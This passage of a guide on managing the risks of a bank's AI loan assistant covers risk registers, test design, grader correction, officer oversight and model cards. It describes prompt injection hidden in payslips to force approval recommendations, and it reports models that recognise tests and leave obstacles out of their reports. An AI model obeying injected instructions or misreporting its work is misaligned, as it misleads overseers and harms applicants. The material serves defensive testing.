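4. Choose a control, and name an owner who has the authority and budget to maintain it.
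5. Rate the residual risk, using evidence of how well the control works.
6. Accept or refuse the residual risk. If the bank refuses it, it must add controls, narrow the use or abandon the system.
7. Set a review date, and list the changes that would bring the review forward.

The owner should not be the only person who judges the result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report concerns companies that make general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it does not bind the bank. However, its division largely matches the three lines, with a committee added for oversight.

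### One complete entry

Suppose the bank receives 100,000 consumer loan applications a year. Its entry for omitted debts might read as follows, with invented figures throughout.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Loan assistant, inventory row 31, model version 4.1, prompt version 12 |
| Cause | The model drops items from long credit bureau reports |
| Event | The summary omits an existing debt and the officer relies on it |
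| Consequence | The officer approves a loan the applicant cannot afford. The applicant faces arrears, fees and a damaged credit record; the bank faces a credit loss and complaints |
| Acceptance limit | At most 10 such loans a year, set on 11 January 2027, before testing |
| Risk before the control | About 40 such loans a year |
| Control | A panel beside the summary lists every debt in the bureau's own data |
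| Evidence | Summary test, 8 February: 10 omissions in 5,000 past applications. Officer trial, 15 February: with the panel, officers caught 34 of 40 planted omissions |
| Assumption | One omission in five hides an unaffordable loan (lending department's estimate) |
| Residual risk | About 6 such loans a year, with a range of 3 to 12 |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending |
| Decision | The credit risk committee accepted the risk on 1 March for six months, provided the department repeats the officer trial with 200 planted omissions by 1 June |
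| Review | 1 September 2027, or before any change to the model, prompt or panel |

A reader can recalculate the ratings from the entry. Ten omissions in 5,000 applications is one in 500, or 200 a year. If one in five hides an unaffordable loan, officers who relied on the summary alone would approve 40 such loans a year. In the trial, officers using the panel missed 15% of the planted omissions, which would reduce the 40 loans to 6. Because the trial had only 40 cases, the 15% is quite uncertain, so the entry gives a range of 3 to 12 loans. The bank's limit is 10, so the committee accepted the risk only for a short period and asked for a larger trial.

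By contrast, an auditor has nothing to check in an entry that reads "Hallucination, medium. Control: human review. Owner: IT," because no test result could show it to be wrong. *Hallucination* usually means that a model's output contains a claim its sources do not support, so it is unclear whether the entry covers an omission. "Medium" could describe the likelihood, the severity or a mixture of the two, before or after the review. The entry names IT as the owner, but the IT department cannot change how officers make lending decisions.

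The draft European standard on AI risk management, discussed below, defines a *record* as a document that states results achieved or provides evidence of activities performed. Several statements in the full entry lead to such records. An auditor could open the two test reports, confirm that the live system still runs version 4.1, and check whether the committee set its limit before seeing the results and had the authority to accept the risk. The bank must also keep earlier versions of the entry, because overwriting them would destroy the evidence of what the committee knew in March.

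An auditable entry can still be inadequate. The weakest number here is the one in five, because it comes from the department that wants the system. The panel also shows only debts known to the credit bureau. It would miss a private loan that appears only in the applicant's bank statements, so that risk needs its own entry.

### Harm to the bank and harm to the applicant

If the six borrowers default at a rate of 30% and the bank loses €5,000 on each default, its expected loss is €9,000 a year. A register that measured severity by the bank's losses would rank this risk near the bottom, even though it might mean years of debt for the borrowers. The gap between the harm to the applicant and the bank's loss is even wider when the bank unjustly refuses a loan, because the bank loses only the profit on that loan.

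International standards use the word "risk" in two ways, which often causes confusion, according to ISO/IEC 23894. That standard follows ISO 31000, under which risk involves a deviation from an organisation's objectives, for better or worse. Other standards, particularly those on safety, count only potential harm as risk. Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should also consider effects on stakeholders and society, but the method is built around their own objectives. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre objects to this focus in its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, arguing that managing risks to an organisation's objectives differs fundamentally from addressing risks to individuals.

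ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on the second task. Its final draft describes an *AI system impact assessment* as a formal, documented process for considering effects on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment covers benefits, harms, failures and foreseeable misuse. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), the British edition, includes a template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits. For the loan assistant, the assessor would ask who is most exposed to an omitted debt, perhaps applicants with joint accounts, and what happens to someone who wrongly receives a loan. The bank could reuse much of this work in its fundamental rights impact assessment.

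The final draft also lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, including new users, different data, a change in the system's performance and a move into another sector. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change. A bank, for example, can refuse a new model version more easily before it goes live than after.

The findings then have to be recorded in the register. It is safest to give each entry two severity ratings, one for the bank and one for the people affected, and to use the higher rating to determine who must approve the risk. Averaging the two could hide a serious harm to those people when the bank's financial loss is small.

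### The European draft, prEN 18228

CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard numbered prEN 18228, covers risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of people such as the applicant. It is written mainly for providers and based on product-safety practice. Its scope clause excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", so a bank that followed it would still need its ordinary risk process for credit losses and lawsuits.

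The draft defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but both the draft and the act let them choose the levels. The draft also distinguishes the residual risk of each hazard from the overall residual risk of the system. This matters because a committee could accept twenty entries individually without considering whether their combined risk is acceptable.

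The draft also requires a *risk management file*, a term it takes from the medical-device standard EN ISO 14971. The file consists of the records and other documents that risk management produces, including the written test plan. A register could serve as its index, but a spreadsheet of ratings without the documents behind it would not meet the requirement.

prEN 18228 has a possible legal role that the ISO/IEC guidance lacks. CEN and CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes it as intended to support Article 9, the act's requirement for risk management. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will benefit from a presumption that they comply with the duties it covers. The JRC explains that documents containing only guidance cannot have this effect. ISO/IEC 23894 is such a document, even though CEN and CENELEC's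 *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) adopted it unchanged as a European standard.

The draft's public enquiry, in which national bodies and others comment, began on 7 May 2026. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gave 11 November as the closing date for comments. No outcome appears to be public as of early December. A catalogue entry lists publication for 30 March 2027, but that date could move. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive enquiry, leaving comments for the next version, but it is unclear whether they will use it here. The related quality management standard, EN 18286, is further ahead. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. Until prEN 18228 is also cited there, a bank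 can use its structure but gains no presumption of compliance from it.

### Risk matrices

Many registers rate risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and severity bands on the other. Each cell has a score or a colour, with colours usually running from green to red. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, examined the mathematical properties of these matrices and noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions.

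To illustrate the main problem, suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, with both scales cut at one third and two thirds to make bands 1, 2 and 3. The score is the product of the two bands, while the expected loss is the product of the underlying values.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 0.1156 |
| Risk B | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.3168 |

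The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is about 2.7 times as large. A bank especially averse to severe harm would put B even further ahead. The error arises because A is just above a boundary on both scales, while B is just below a severity boundary and the matrix scores it the same as the least severe risk in its band.

The boundaries are also arbitrary, a point made in eight2late's blog post explaining Cox's argument, *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009). If the bank moved the lower likelihood cut from one third to 0.30, B would score 2 × 3 = 6 and overtake A, though neither risk had changed. Risks with the same score can also differ greatly. A risk at (0.66, 0.66) would score 4, as A does, but its expected loss is nearly four times A's.

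Cox found that the errors were worst where frequent risks tend to be mild and severe risks tend to be rare. The risks in an AI register may well follow this pattern. For example, the loan assistant might often misspell an employer's name and only occasionally omit a mortgage, and these are the two risks the bank most needs to rank correctly.

Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts many of these limitations but argues that a matrix helps people in a workshop stay on track, gives some consistency and prompts discussion that can be more useful than the rating. In a later reply to critics, Talbot adds that judging a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs does not reflect how people use it. These are fair arguments for using a matrix to guide discussion, but weaker ones for using its scores to decide which risks receive money or reach the board, because Cox showed that ranking risks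 this way is unreliable.

An alternative to bands is fully quantitative assessment. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for this approach, with value ranges and probability distributions instead of ranks. The entry above partly follows it by giving loans per year and a range. However, numbers can create false confidence, particularly when one of them is a department's guess. Few people would also agree on how many unjust refusals are as bad as one unaffordable loan.

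Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk software, suggests spending less time on whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more on mapping scenarios and checking that the critical controls are reliable. For the loan assistant, this would mean testing whether the panel still loads when an applicant has two bureau files. The bank would still need to decide which controls to check first. It could keep the matrix to illustrate committee papers, rank the entries by their underlying estimates, and send every risk in the top severity band for full review, however unlikely.

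## What test results support a decision to go live?

The register entry for omitted debts relies on two tests, one that checks the assistant's summaries and one that checks the officers who read them. Other risks need their own tests, and much of the difficulty is judging how much a good result proves.

### Turning a risk into a test

The bank might define a *serious error* as a statement or omission that would lead a competent officer who relied on the summary to the wrong decision. An invented income or a missing mortgage would usually qualify, but a misspelt employer's name would not. "Inaccurate summary" is too vague to test, since two reviewers could disagree about almost every case. Two experienced officers could check each summary against the documents separately, with a third settling disagreements. If the first two disagree on 5% of files, the bank needs a sharper definition before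 it can measure an error rate of 1%.

Suppose the pass mark is serious errors in under 1% of applications. On 100,000 applications a year, that allows almost 1,000 faulty summaries, so the bank has to explain why the figure is acceptable. It could compare the assistant with the existing process: if officers' summaries contain serious errors in 2% of files, 1% would be an improvement. The register's tighter limit on omitted debts still applies. The committee should set the general pass mark before anyone sees results, because a pass mark of 1% chosen after a test showed 0.9% proves very little.

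The test cases should be a random sample of recent applications, including the bad scans, joint accounts and half-finished forms. Staff who pick "typical" files will tend to leave out the ones the assistant is most likely to get wrong.

Finally, the testers record the exact configuration they ran, including the document-reading software and the officer's screen. PwC's *Annual Report 2025* describes a test of 1,464 outputs from an AI assistant at the British bank Virgin Money, in which better prompts raised accuracy from 40% to 85%. *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, by the testing firm Resaro, reports that the same language model could pass or fail tests for unsupported claims depending on the prompt and context. Both firms sell such work, so their figures may be generous, but a vendor's score for a model is still weak evidence about an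 application built on it.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the testers check the system's summaries of 300 applications and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were exactly 1%, each summary would have a 99% chance of containing no serious error, and all 300 would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of containing none. Because a system with that error rate would rarely produce this result, the testers can put a *95% upper bound* of about 1% on the error rate. If they calculated bounds this way in many tests, the true rate would exceed the bound in at most 5% of them. When a test finds no failures, 3 divided by the number of cases is a good approximation of the bound.

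Suppose they check 600 applications and find two serious errors. The observed rate is 0.33%, a third of the pass mark, but the upper bound is about 1.05%, so the assistant fails. A system with a true error rate of 1% would produce two errors or fewer in about 6% of such tests, slightly more than the 5% allowed. The assistant would have passed with two errors in 628 cases, one in 473 or none in 299.

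Small tests fail many good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a serious error. With 3,000 cases, the bank could allow 20 errors, and the same assistant would pass about nine times in ten. But if an officer needs 20 minutes to check a file, 3,000 files take 1,000 hours. The bank could use 5,000 cases in its test for omitted debts because software can compare a summary with the credit bureau's list, whereas only a person can judge most other serious errors.

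The calculation also assumes that the testers fixed the number of cases in advance and reported every attempt. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test once. If the bank draws a new sample after each failure and tries up to five times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22%. A file containing only the successful test would look the same as one from a bank that passed on the first attempt. Running one application five times shows how much the output varies, but it counts as only one case.

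### Customer groups and disparity tests

An acceptable overall rate can hide a group for which the assistant works badly. The table splits the 600 applications into three groups.

| Applicants | Cases | Serious errors | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, domestic documents | 480 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Self-employed, domestic documents | 90 | 0 | 3.3% |
| With foreign documents | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
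| All | 600 | 2 | 1.05% |

The testers have the least evidence about applicants with foreign documents, even though they found no errors in that group. To bring the bound on the error rate below 1% for every group, they would need at least 299 error-free cases in each. They could draw extra cases from the small groups, provided they weight each group by its true share when they calculate the overall rate. The bank could also launch the assistant for salaried applicants first, once that group has passed, and keep the existing process for the others.

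A *disparity test* measures whether the recommendations are harsher for some applicants than for others with the same finances, which error rates do not show. The simplest version compares approval rates between groups, but a gap may reflect real differences in income or debt. A matched test holds income and debt constant. The testers copy an application, change only the details that suggest the applicant's ethnicity, such as the name, and submit both versions.

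Suppose testers run 1,000 pairs of applications and the recommendation is the same in 970. In the other 30, it is harsher for the applicant from group B 22 times and for the applicant from group A eight times. If the changed details made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. The testers therefore have fairly good evidence of a disparity, with a net size of 14 applications in 1,000. They should also submit some identical pairs to separate the disparity from the assistant's ordinary variation between runs.

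Even if changing an applicant's name makes no difference to the result, the system may still treat ethnic groups differently, because the address, employer and spending in the bank statements stay the same and any of them may stand in for ethnicity. Changing all of them may produce an applicant who could not exist. A small test can also miss a real difference, so a finding of "no significant disparity" should include the largest disparity the test could have missed. If the bank compares twenty pairs of groups, it should expect about one apparent disparity at the 5% level from chance alone.

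The bank must also decide what equal treatment means, because testing cannot settle that question. If two groups have different true default rates, a system generally cannot give them equal approval rates and also make equally accurate predictions about both. The bank should also compare final decisions across groups, because testing the recommendations alone would not reveal whether officers override the assistant more often for one group.

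### Using a second model as the grader

Because human checking is slow, many testers have another language model grade the outputs, a method called *LLM-as-a-judge*. The grader might check the summary against the loan documents and flag any serious error. Its own mistakes distort the count of failures, and two rates measure how accurate it is. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and *specificity* is the share of good outputs it passes.

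Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that dates from a 1978 method for imperfect medical tests. Their formula counts correct answers. Rearranged to count failures, it is:

failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 5% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, the corrected failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2.6%. In 10,000 outputs there would be about 260 real failures, of which the grader would catch 208. It would also wrongly flag about 292 of the 9,740 good outputs, giving 500 flags in total. False alarms outnumber real failures here because most outputs are good. With this grader, the raw flag rate overstates the true failure rate when the true rate is below about 13% and understates it above that.

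The corrected figure is uncertain too, because the bank has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a sample that people have also graded. Suppose the grader flagged 250 of 5,000 outputs, and the calibration set held 100 known failures and 300 good outputs. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to about 5%, which is too wide to show whether the assistant meets a 1% pass mark. With 3,000 good outputs, the interval narrows to between 1.5% and 3.8%, which is enough to show that the assistant fails. At low failure rates, most of the uncertainty comes from the grader's false alarms, so the bank learns more from grading extra good outputs than from collecting extra failures.

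Having officers read all 250 flagged outputs may cost less. They would find about 104 real failures. Dividing 104 by the grader's 80% sensitivity gives an estimate of 130 failures in 5,000 outputs, or 2.6% again. False alarms no longer affect the estimate because the officers have ruled them out. The officers would still need to read a sample of unflagged outputs or plant known errors to learn what share of failures the grader misses.

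A calibration set can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if the test and calibration sets contain different proportions of good answers, but only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A grader that reliably spots invented incomes in one model's answers may miss subtler omissions in another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls for a specific justification for using one calibration across several models. It also warns that when two models score almost the same, a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead, which is a risk for a bank using an AI grader to choose between vendors. An auditor should be able to find the raw flagged rate, the corrected rate, the size of the calibration set and the sources of uncertainty included in the interval.

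### Testing the officers' check

The bank relies on its officers to catch the assistant's errors, so it also needs to test how well they do this. If 1% of summaries contain a serious error and officers miss 40% of those errors, 0.4% of applications, or 400 a year at this bank, go forward with an undetected serious error.

Multiplying the two figures is valid only if officers miss every type of error at the same rate, or if the trial contains the same mix of errors as real use. Suppose officers miss 10% of obvious errors, such as an impossible income, and 70% of subtle ones, such as an omitted private loan. A trial with equal numbers of each would show a miss rate of 40%. If nine in ten real errors are subtle, the miss rate in real use is 64%, and 640 faulty applications a year get through. The planted errors should therefore copy the ones the assistant makes.

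Experiments in medicine suggest that a miss rate of 40% is plausible. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

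Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors trained in AI to receive a language model's advice with or without planted errors. Doctors who received advice with errors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. Both experiments are small, and credit officers work with different material, but the results show that having a qualified person at the end of the process does not by itself establish that oversight works.

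A useful trial would give officers their normal workload without telling them which files contain errors. Errors should be fairly rare, since people who find a mistake in every fourth file are likely to stay more alert than those who find one in every hundred. A comparison group working without the assistant would show whether it improves the bank's decisions overall. The bank should also count how often officers reject a correct recommendation, because an officer who distrusts every recommendation will catch every error but save no time.

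### Attacks and trial running

A random sample of past applications will contain few attacks, if any. In *adversarial testing*, also called red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. For the loan assistant, they might put an instruction to recommend approval into a payslip, first in visible text, then in white text on a white background, and finally split across two documents. After each attempt, they would check whether the recommendation changed and whether the officer's screen showed anything unusual.

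The confidence bounds above do not apply to attack tests. If 300 attacks fail, the testers cannot conclude that fewer than 1% of real attacks would succeed, because an attacker looks for one that works and then repeats it. The report should state who attacked the system, how long they had, what access they had and which methods they tried. When developers fix a weakness, the testers need to try new variants of the attack, since repeating the original shows only that the developers blocked that exact wording. The bank will usually get better protection from controls that do not depend on the model, such as software that removes hidden text and a rule that the assistant can never approve a loan itself.

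*Trial running* shows how the assistant performs on current work. The bank sends it live applications, but officers decide as before, without seeing its output. In four weeks the bank would collect about 7,700 applications with the current mix of customers and documents, and learn about delays and outages. A senior officer could then review the cases in which the assistant and the original officer disagreed, without knowing which recommendation was the assistant's.

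The reviewer should check a random sample of cases in which the assistant and the officer agreed, as well as the disagreements, because both may make the same mistake. Since the officers never see the summaries, the trial cannot show whether they would rely on them too much. The bank would need the planted-error trial for that, followed by a limited launch in one or two branches.

### What outside testers found in Singapore

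Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot gives the best public picture of how organisations do this work in practice. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began the pilot in February 2025. They paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The rules required an outside party to test the whole application, not only the underlying model, and excluded reviews of internal processes.

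AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on participants from Singapore and eight other places, across ten industries including banking and health care. Twelve of the applications served internal users, and twelve had a person in the loop. Most deployers were concerned about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules specific to the use, and unsafe content. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for unsafe content in public applications. They mostly built their own test cases, and many added attacks or simulated conversations. Human reviewers or an AI grader usually judged the results.

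The case closest to the loan assistant was a Standard Chartered tool that drafts emails to clients using their data, their investment preferences and the bank's market views. PwC tested it for unsupported claims, missing content, unstable behaviour and breaches of internal rules, using synthetic data, expert reviewers and an AI grader. The grader made it practical to check many outputs, but PwC struggled to build representative samples and turn compliance requirements into measurable criteria. A bank testing the loan assistant should expect to spend much of its effort on the same two tasks.

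The foundation drew four lessons from the pilot:

- Decide which risks matter in the particular setting before designing tests.
- Expect to create test data, because no participant had a suitable set ready.
- Test intermediate steps as well as final outputs.
- Use AI graders with careful design and human calibration.

The third lesson is especially useful for the loan assistant. If a summary omits a debt, the document-reading software may have failed to extract the text from the page, or the model may have received the text and left the debt out. These faults need different repairs, and testing only the finished summary doesn't show which one occurred.

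The pilot is weaker evidence about decisions to go live. Of its 17 applications, 16 were already in production, according to the AI Verify Foundation, seven of them in beta or with a limited group of users. The main report gathers practitioners' experience and does not measure whether applications that tested well later failed less often.

A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation had counted 30 tested applications from 14 sectors. One was a Singapore hospital's chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and dosing. Another was a Thai banking group's internal assistant, which testers tried in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. For a third, a customer service chatbot, testers added risks related to religion, royalty,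 politics and race. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that developers cannot simply copy guardrails, the filters on a system's inputs and outputs, from one setting to another.

In May 2026, the foundation also announced an accreditation programme for testing firms. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, expects it to help companies looking for outsiders to attack their products before launch. A bank could use accreditation to judge whether a tester is competent, but it would still have to decide whether the tests fit its own use of the system.

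### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in live use. Some recent models give reason to doubt this. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists two relevant findings among the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The language model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that it recognises when someone is testing it. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar habit in the loan assistant might produce a confident summary that never mentions an unreadable bank statement.

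Mowshowitz argues that the earlier model already recognised many tests without saying so. If so, counting its written remarks about being tested would understate how often it recognised a test. OpenAI cautions in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

These findings come mainly from tests of whether a model follows its developer's rules, often in situations designed to tempt it to break them. They do not show that a model would summarise a payslip more carefully during a test. Even so, a bank can easily reduce the risk by testing with past applications, sent through the same software and prompt as live ones. These give the model few clues that it is being tested, unlike synthetic applications with names such as "Test Applicant" and round-number salaries. Trial running is better still, because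 the applications are live. The bank can then compare the trial's error rate with that of its earlier tests, and would need to explain any clear difference before launch.

### Teams of agents

The loan assistant makes one call to one model. A later version might divide the work among several agents, with one reading payslips, another checking the credit report and a third writing the recommendation. Good results from a single agent may not predict how the team will behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one agent managed eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times.

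In one task, agents working alone or in teams built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the software showed which goal the agents had favoured. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

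The ranking was different on a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its gap on another.

The researchers attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent keeps to its own part and none takes responsibility for the whole. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice the harm and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents led by 24 percentage points, which fell to about 4 once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the recommender task, so there may also be other causes.

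The most reliable way to close the gap was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write a shared safety specification. Even this only partly closed the gap for one model in the recommender task. Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed it.

The study covers one company's models and forces a choice between safety and cost that most loan applications don't involve. It is still a good reason not to rely on separate tests of each agent as evidence that a team of them works. The agent reading payslips and the one reading credit reports could each pass while neither checks that every debt reaches the final summary. If the bank adopts such a design, it should rerun the 1% test on the assembled system and give officers new planted errors taken from the team's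 own mistakes.

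## What do model cards and technical files record, and how far can an auditor rely on them?

Committee members, auditors and customers mostly rely on short summaries of the bank's test results rather than the full reports. The best known of these summaries is the *model card*. An auditor can rely on a card only as far as they can trace its statements to test reports and other records.

### Where model cards came from

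Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish one or two pages about it. At the time, faults in commercial systems often came to light only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation that came with models said little about how performance varied between groups, so a card would have nine sections:

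- *Model details*: developer, date, version, type, licence and a contact.
- *Intended use*: planned uses and users, and uses that are out of scope.
- *Factors*: groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect performance.
- *Metrics*: the measures chosen and any decision thresholds.
- *Evaluation data*: the test data, and why the developer chose it.
- *Training data*: the same details where possible, or at least a minimum.
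- *Quantitative analyses*: results for each group and for combinations of groups.
- *Ethical considerations*.
- *Caveats and recommendations*.

Mitchell and colleagues use a failed 1976 lawsuit to explain why model cards should report results for combinations of groups. Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were White secretaries, and the Black people were men in factory jobs. Similarly, the loan assistant might work well for self-employed applicants and for applicants with foreign documents, but badly for applicants in both groups.

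A companion document, the *datasheet for datasets*, records a dataset's purpose and contents, and how it was collected and processed. Timnit Gebru, who also worked on model cards, and her colleagues based it on the sheets that describe how electronic components perform under different conditions. The vendor does not disclose its training data, so the bank cannot write a datasheet for it, but the bank can write one for its own test data, stating which months the applications came from, how the testers drew the sample and which files they excluded.

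In their original proposal for model cards, Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to describe their training data, and they do not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. A vendor can therefore follow the format and still disclose very little about how it built the model.

### From a model to a system

The vendor's card covers the model as sold, but credit officers use a system that the bank built around it. A *system card* also describes the other parts:

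- *Prompts*: the fixed instructions, with a version number.
- *Retrieval sources*: the documents that the software fetches for the model, such as the relevant pages of the lending policy.
- *Tools*: anything the model can operate, such as a calculator or a payment system. The loan assistant has none, which limits the damage a hidden instruction could do.
- *Filters*: software that checks or alters what goes into the model or comes out.
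- *Human steps*: who sees the output, what else is on their screen and what they can override.

Changing any of these can alter the results even if the model stays the same, as better prompts did in PwC's test at Virgin Money.

Large AI developers use the term "system card" differently. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models mostly report tests of the model and the developer's own safeguards. They do not cover a customer's prompt, documents or staff, so the bank still has to write its own system card.

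There is no agreed template for documenting a whole AI system. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The draft excludes even the filters that vendors usually supply with a model, because NIST found no principled way to include some components and exclude others. It leaves whole systems to future work because NIST considers documentation practices for them less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

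### A card for the loan assistant

The bank's card might look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Loan assistant, inventory row 31; model version 4.1, prompt version 12; card updated 2 March 2027 |
| Intended use | Summarises consumer loan applications and recommends approve, refer or decline to a credit officer, who decides |
| Out-of-scope uses | Business loans; decisions without an officer; conversations with applicants |
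| Inputs and tools | Application form, payslips, bank statements, credit bureau report, lending policy; no tools |
| Filters | Software removes hidden text from uploaded documents |
| Human steps | A panel shows the officer every debt in the bureau's data; in a trial, officers caught 34 of 40 planted omissions |
| Test data | 3,000 applications drawn at random from those received in 2026 |
| Results | Serious errors in 12 summaries (0.4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.65%) |
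| Limitation | Some debts appear only in bank statements. In a test on 20 February, the summary left out 18 of 200 such debts, and the panel does not show them. Before approving a loan, officers must check the statements for regular repayments |
| Contact | Head of consumer lending |

The limitation is useful because it covers when the summary is likely to fail, how often it failed in the test, why the panel will not help and what officers should do instead.

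Many cards would have this instead: "The system may occasionally produce inaccurate output. Users should exercise appropriate judgement." This warning applies to every AI system and would not change what an officer does. It mainly lets the bank say later that it had warned people. Like a vague entry in the risk register, it gives an auditor nothing to check.

### What the Annex IV file adds

The technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems covers the same subjects in much more depth.

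| Card field | Annex IV heading | What the file adds |
|---|---|---|
| System, intended use | General description | Versions of related software, hardware, the officer's screen, instructions for use |
| Inputs, tools, filters | Elements and development | Architecture, design choices and the reasons for them, cybersecurity measures |
| Test data, results | Elements and development; performance metrics | Test logs, reports that the people responsible have dated and signed, reasons for choosing the metrics |
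| Human steps | Elements and development; operation and control | An assessment of the oversight that officers need to provide |
| Limitation | Operation and control | Accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, sources of risk |

The file's other headings, from risk management to monitoring after launch, have no counterpart on the card. They mostly cover what the bank did and will do, while a card mainly describes the system. An auditor would therefore learn little from even a good card about whether the bank met its legal duties.

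Annex IV also requires, where relevant, datasheets describing the training data, an idea taken from the research literature. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) went further and proposed separate model and data cards with fields tied to provisions of the draft act. Its references to the act predate the final text, but the method is still useful. If the bank labels each field with the legal requirement it serves, an empty field shows where the file is incomplete.

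### Machine-readable records and the NIST draft

A model card in a PDF is hard to keep up to date when the system changes often. An *AI bill of materials* is an inventory of a system's components in a format that software can read. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the packages inside a program so that users can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Of the two main formats, CycloneDX added support for machine learning models, including the contents of a model card, in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024.

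Each component has an entry with its name, version, supplier and often a *hash*, a short string that a program calculates from a file and that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the test report for the loan assistant contains the hash of prompt version 12, an auditor can calculate the hash of the prompt now in use and compare the two. A mismatch shows that someone has changed the prompt since the test, even if the card still lists version 12.

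This works for the bank's prompt, policy documents and software, but not for the model, because the bank never holds the model file and can record only the version name that the vendor reports. An inventory also contains no evidence that the components work well together. If staff compile it by hand, it can omit the same things as the card, so it is more reliable if the bank's deployment software generates it.

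NIST's draft covers documentation rather than component inventories, but it also recommends publishing records that both people and machines can read. Information that does not fit a fixed structure, such as most limitations, can be included in the machine-readable version as free text under a broad field like "intended use". The draft contains templates for datasets and models, and *profiles* that let users extend them.

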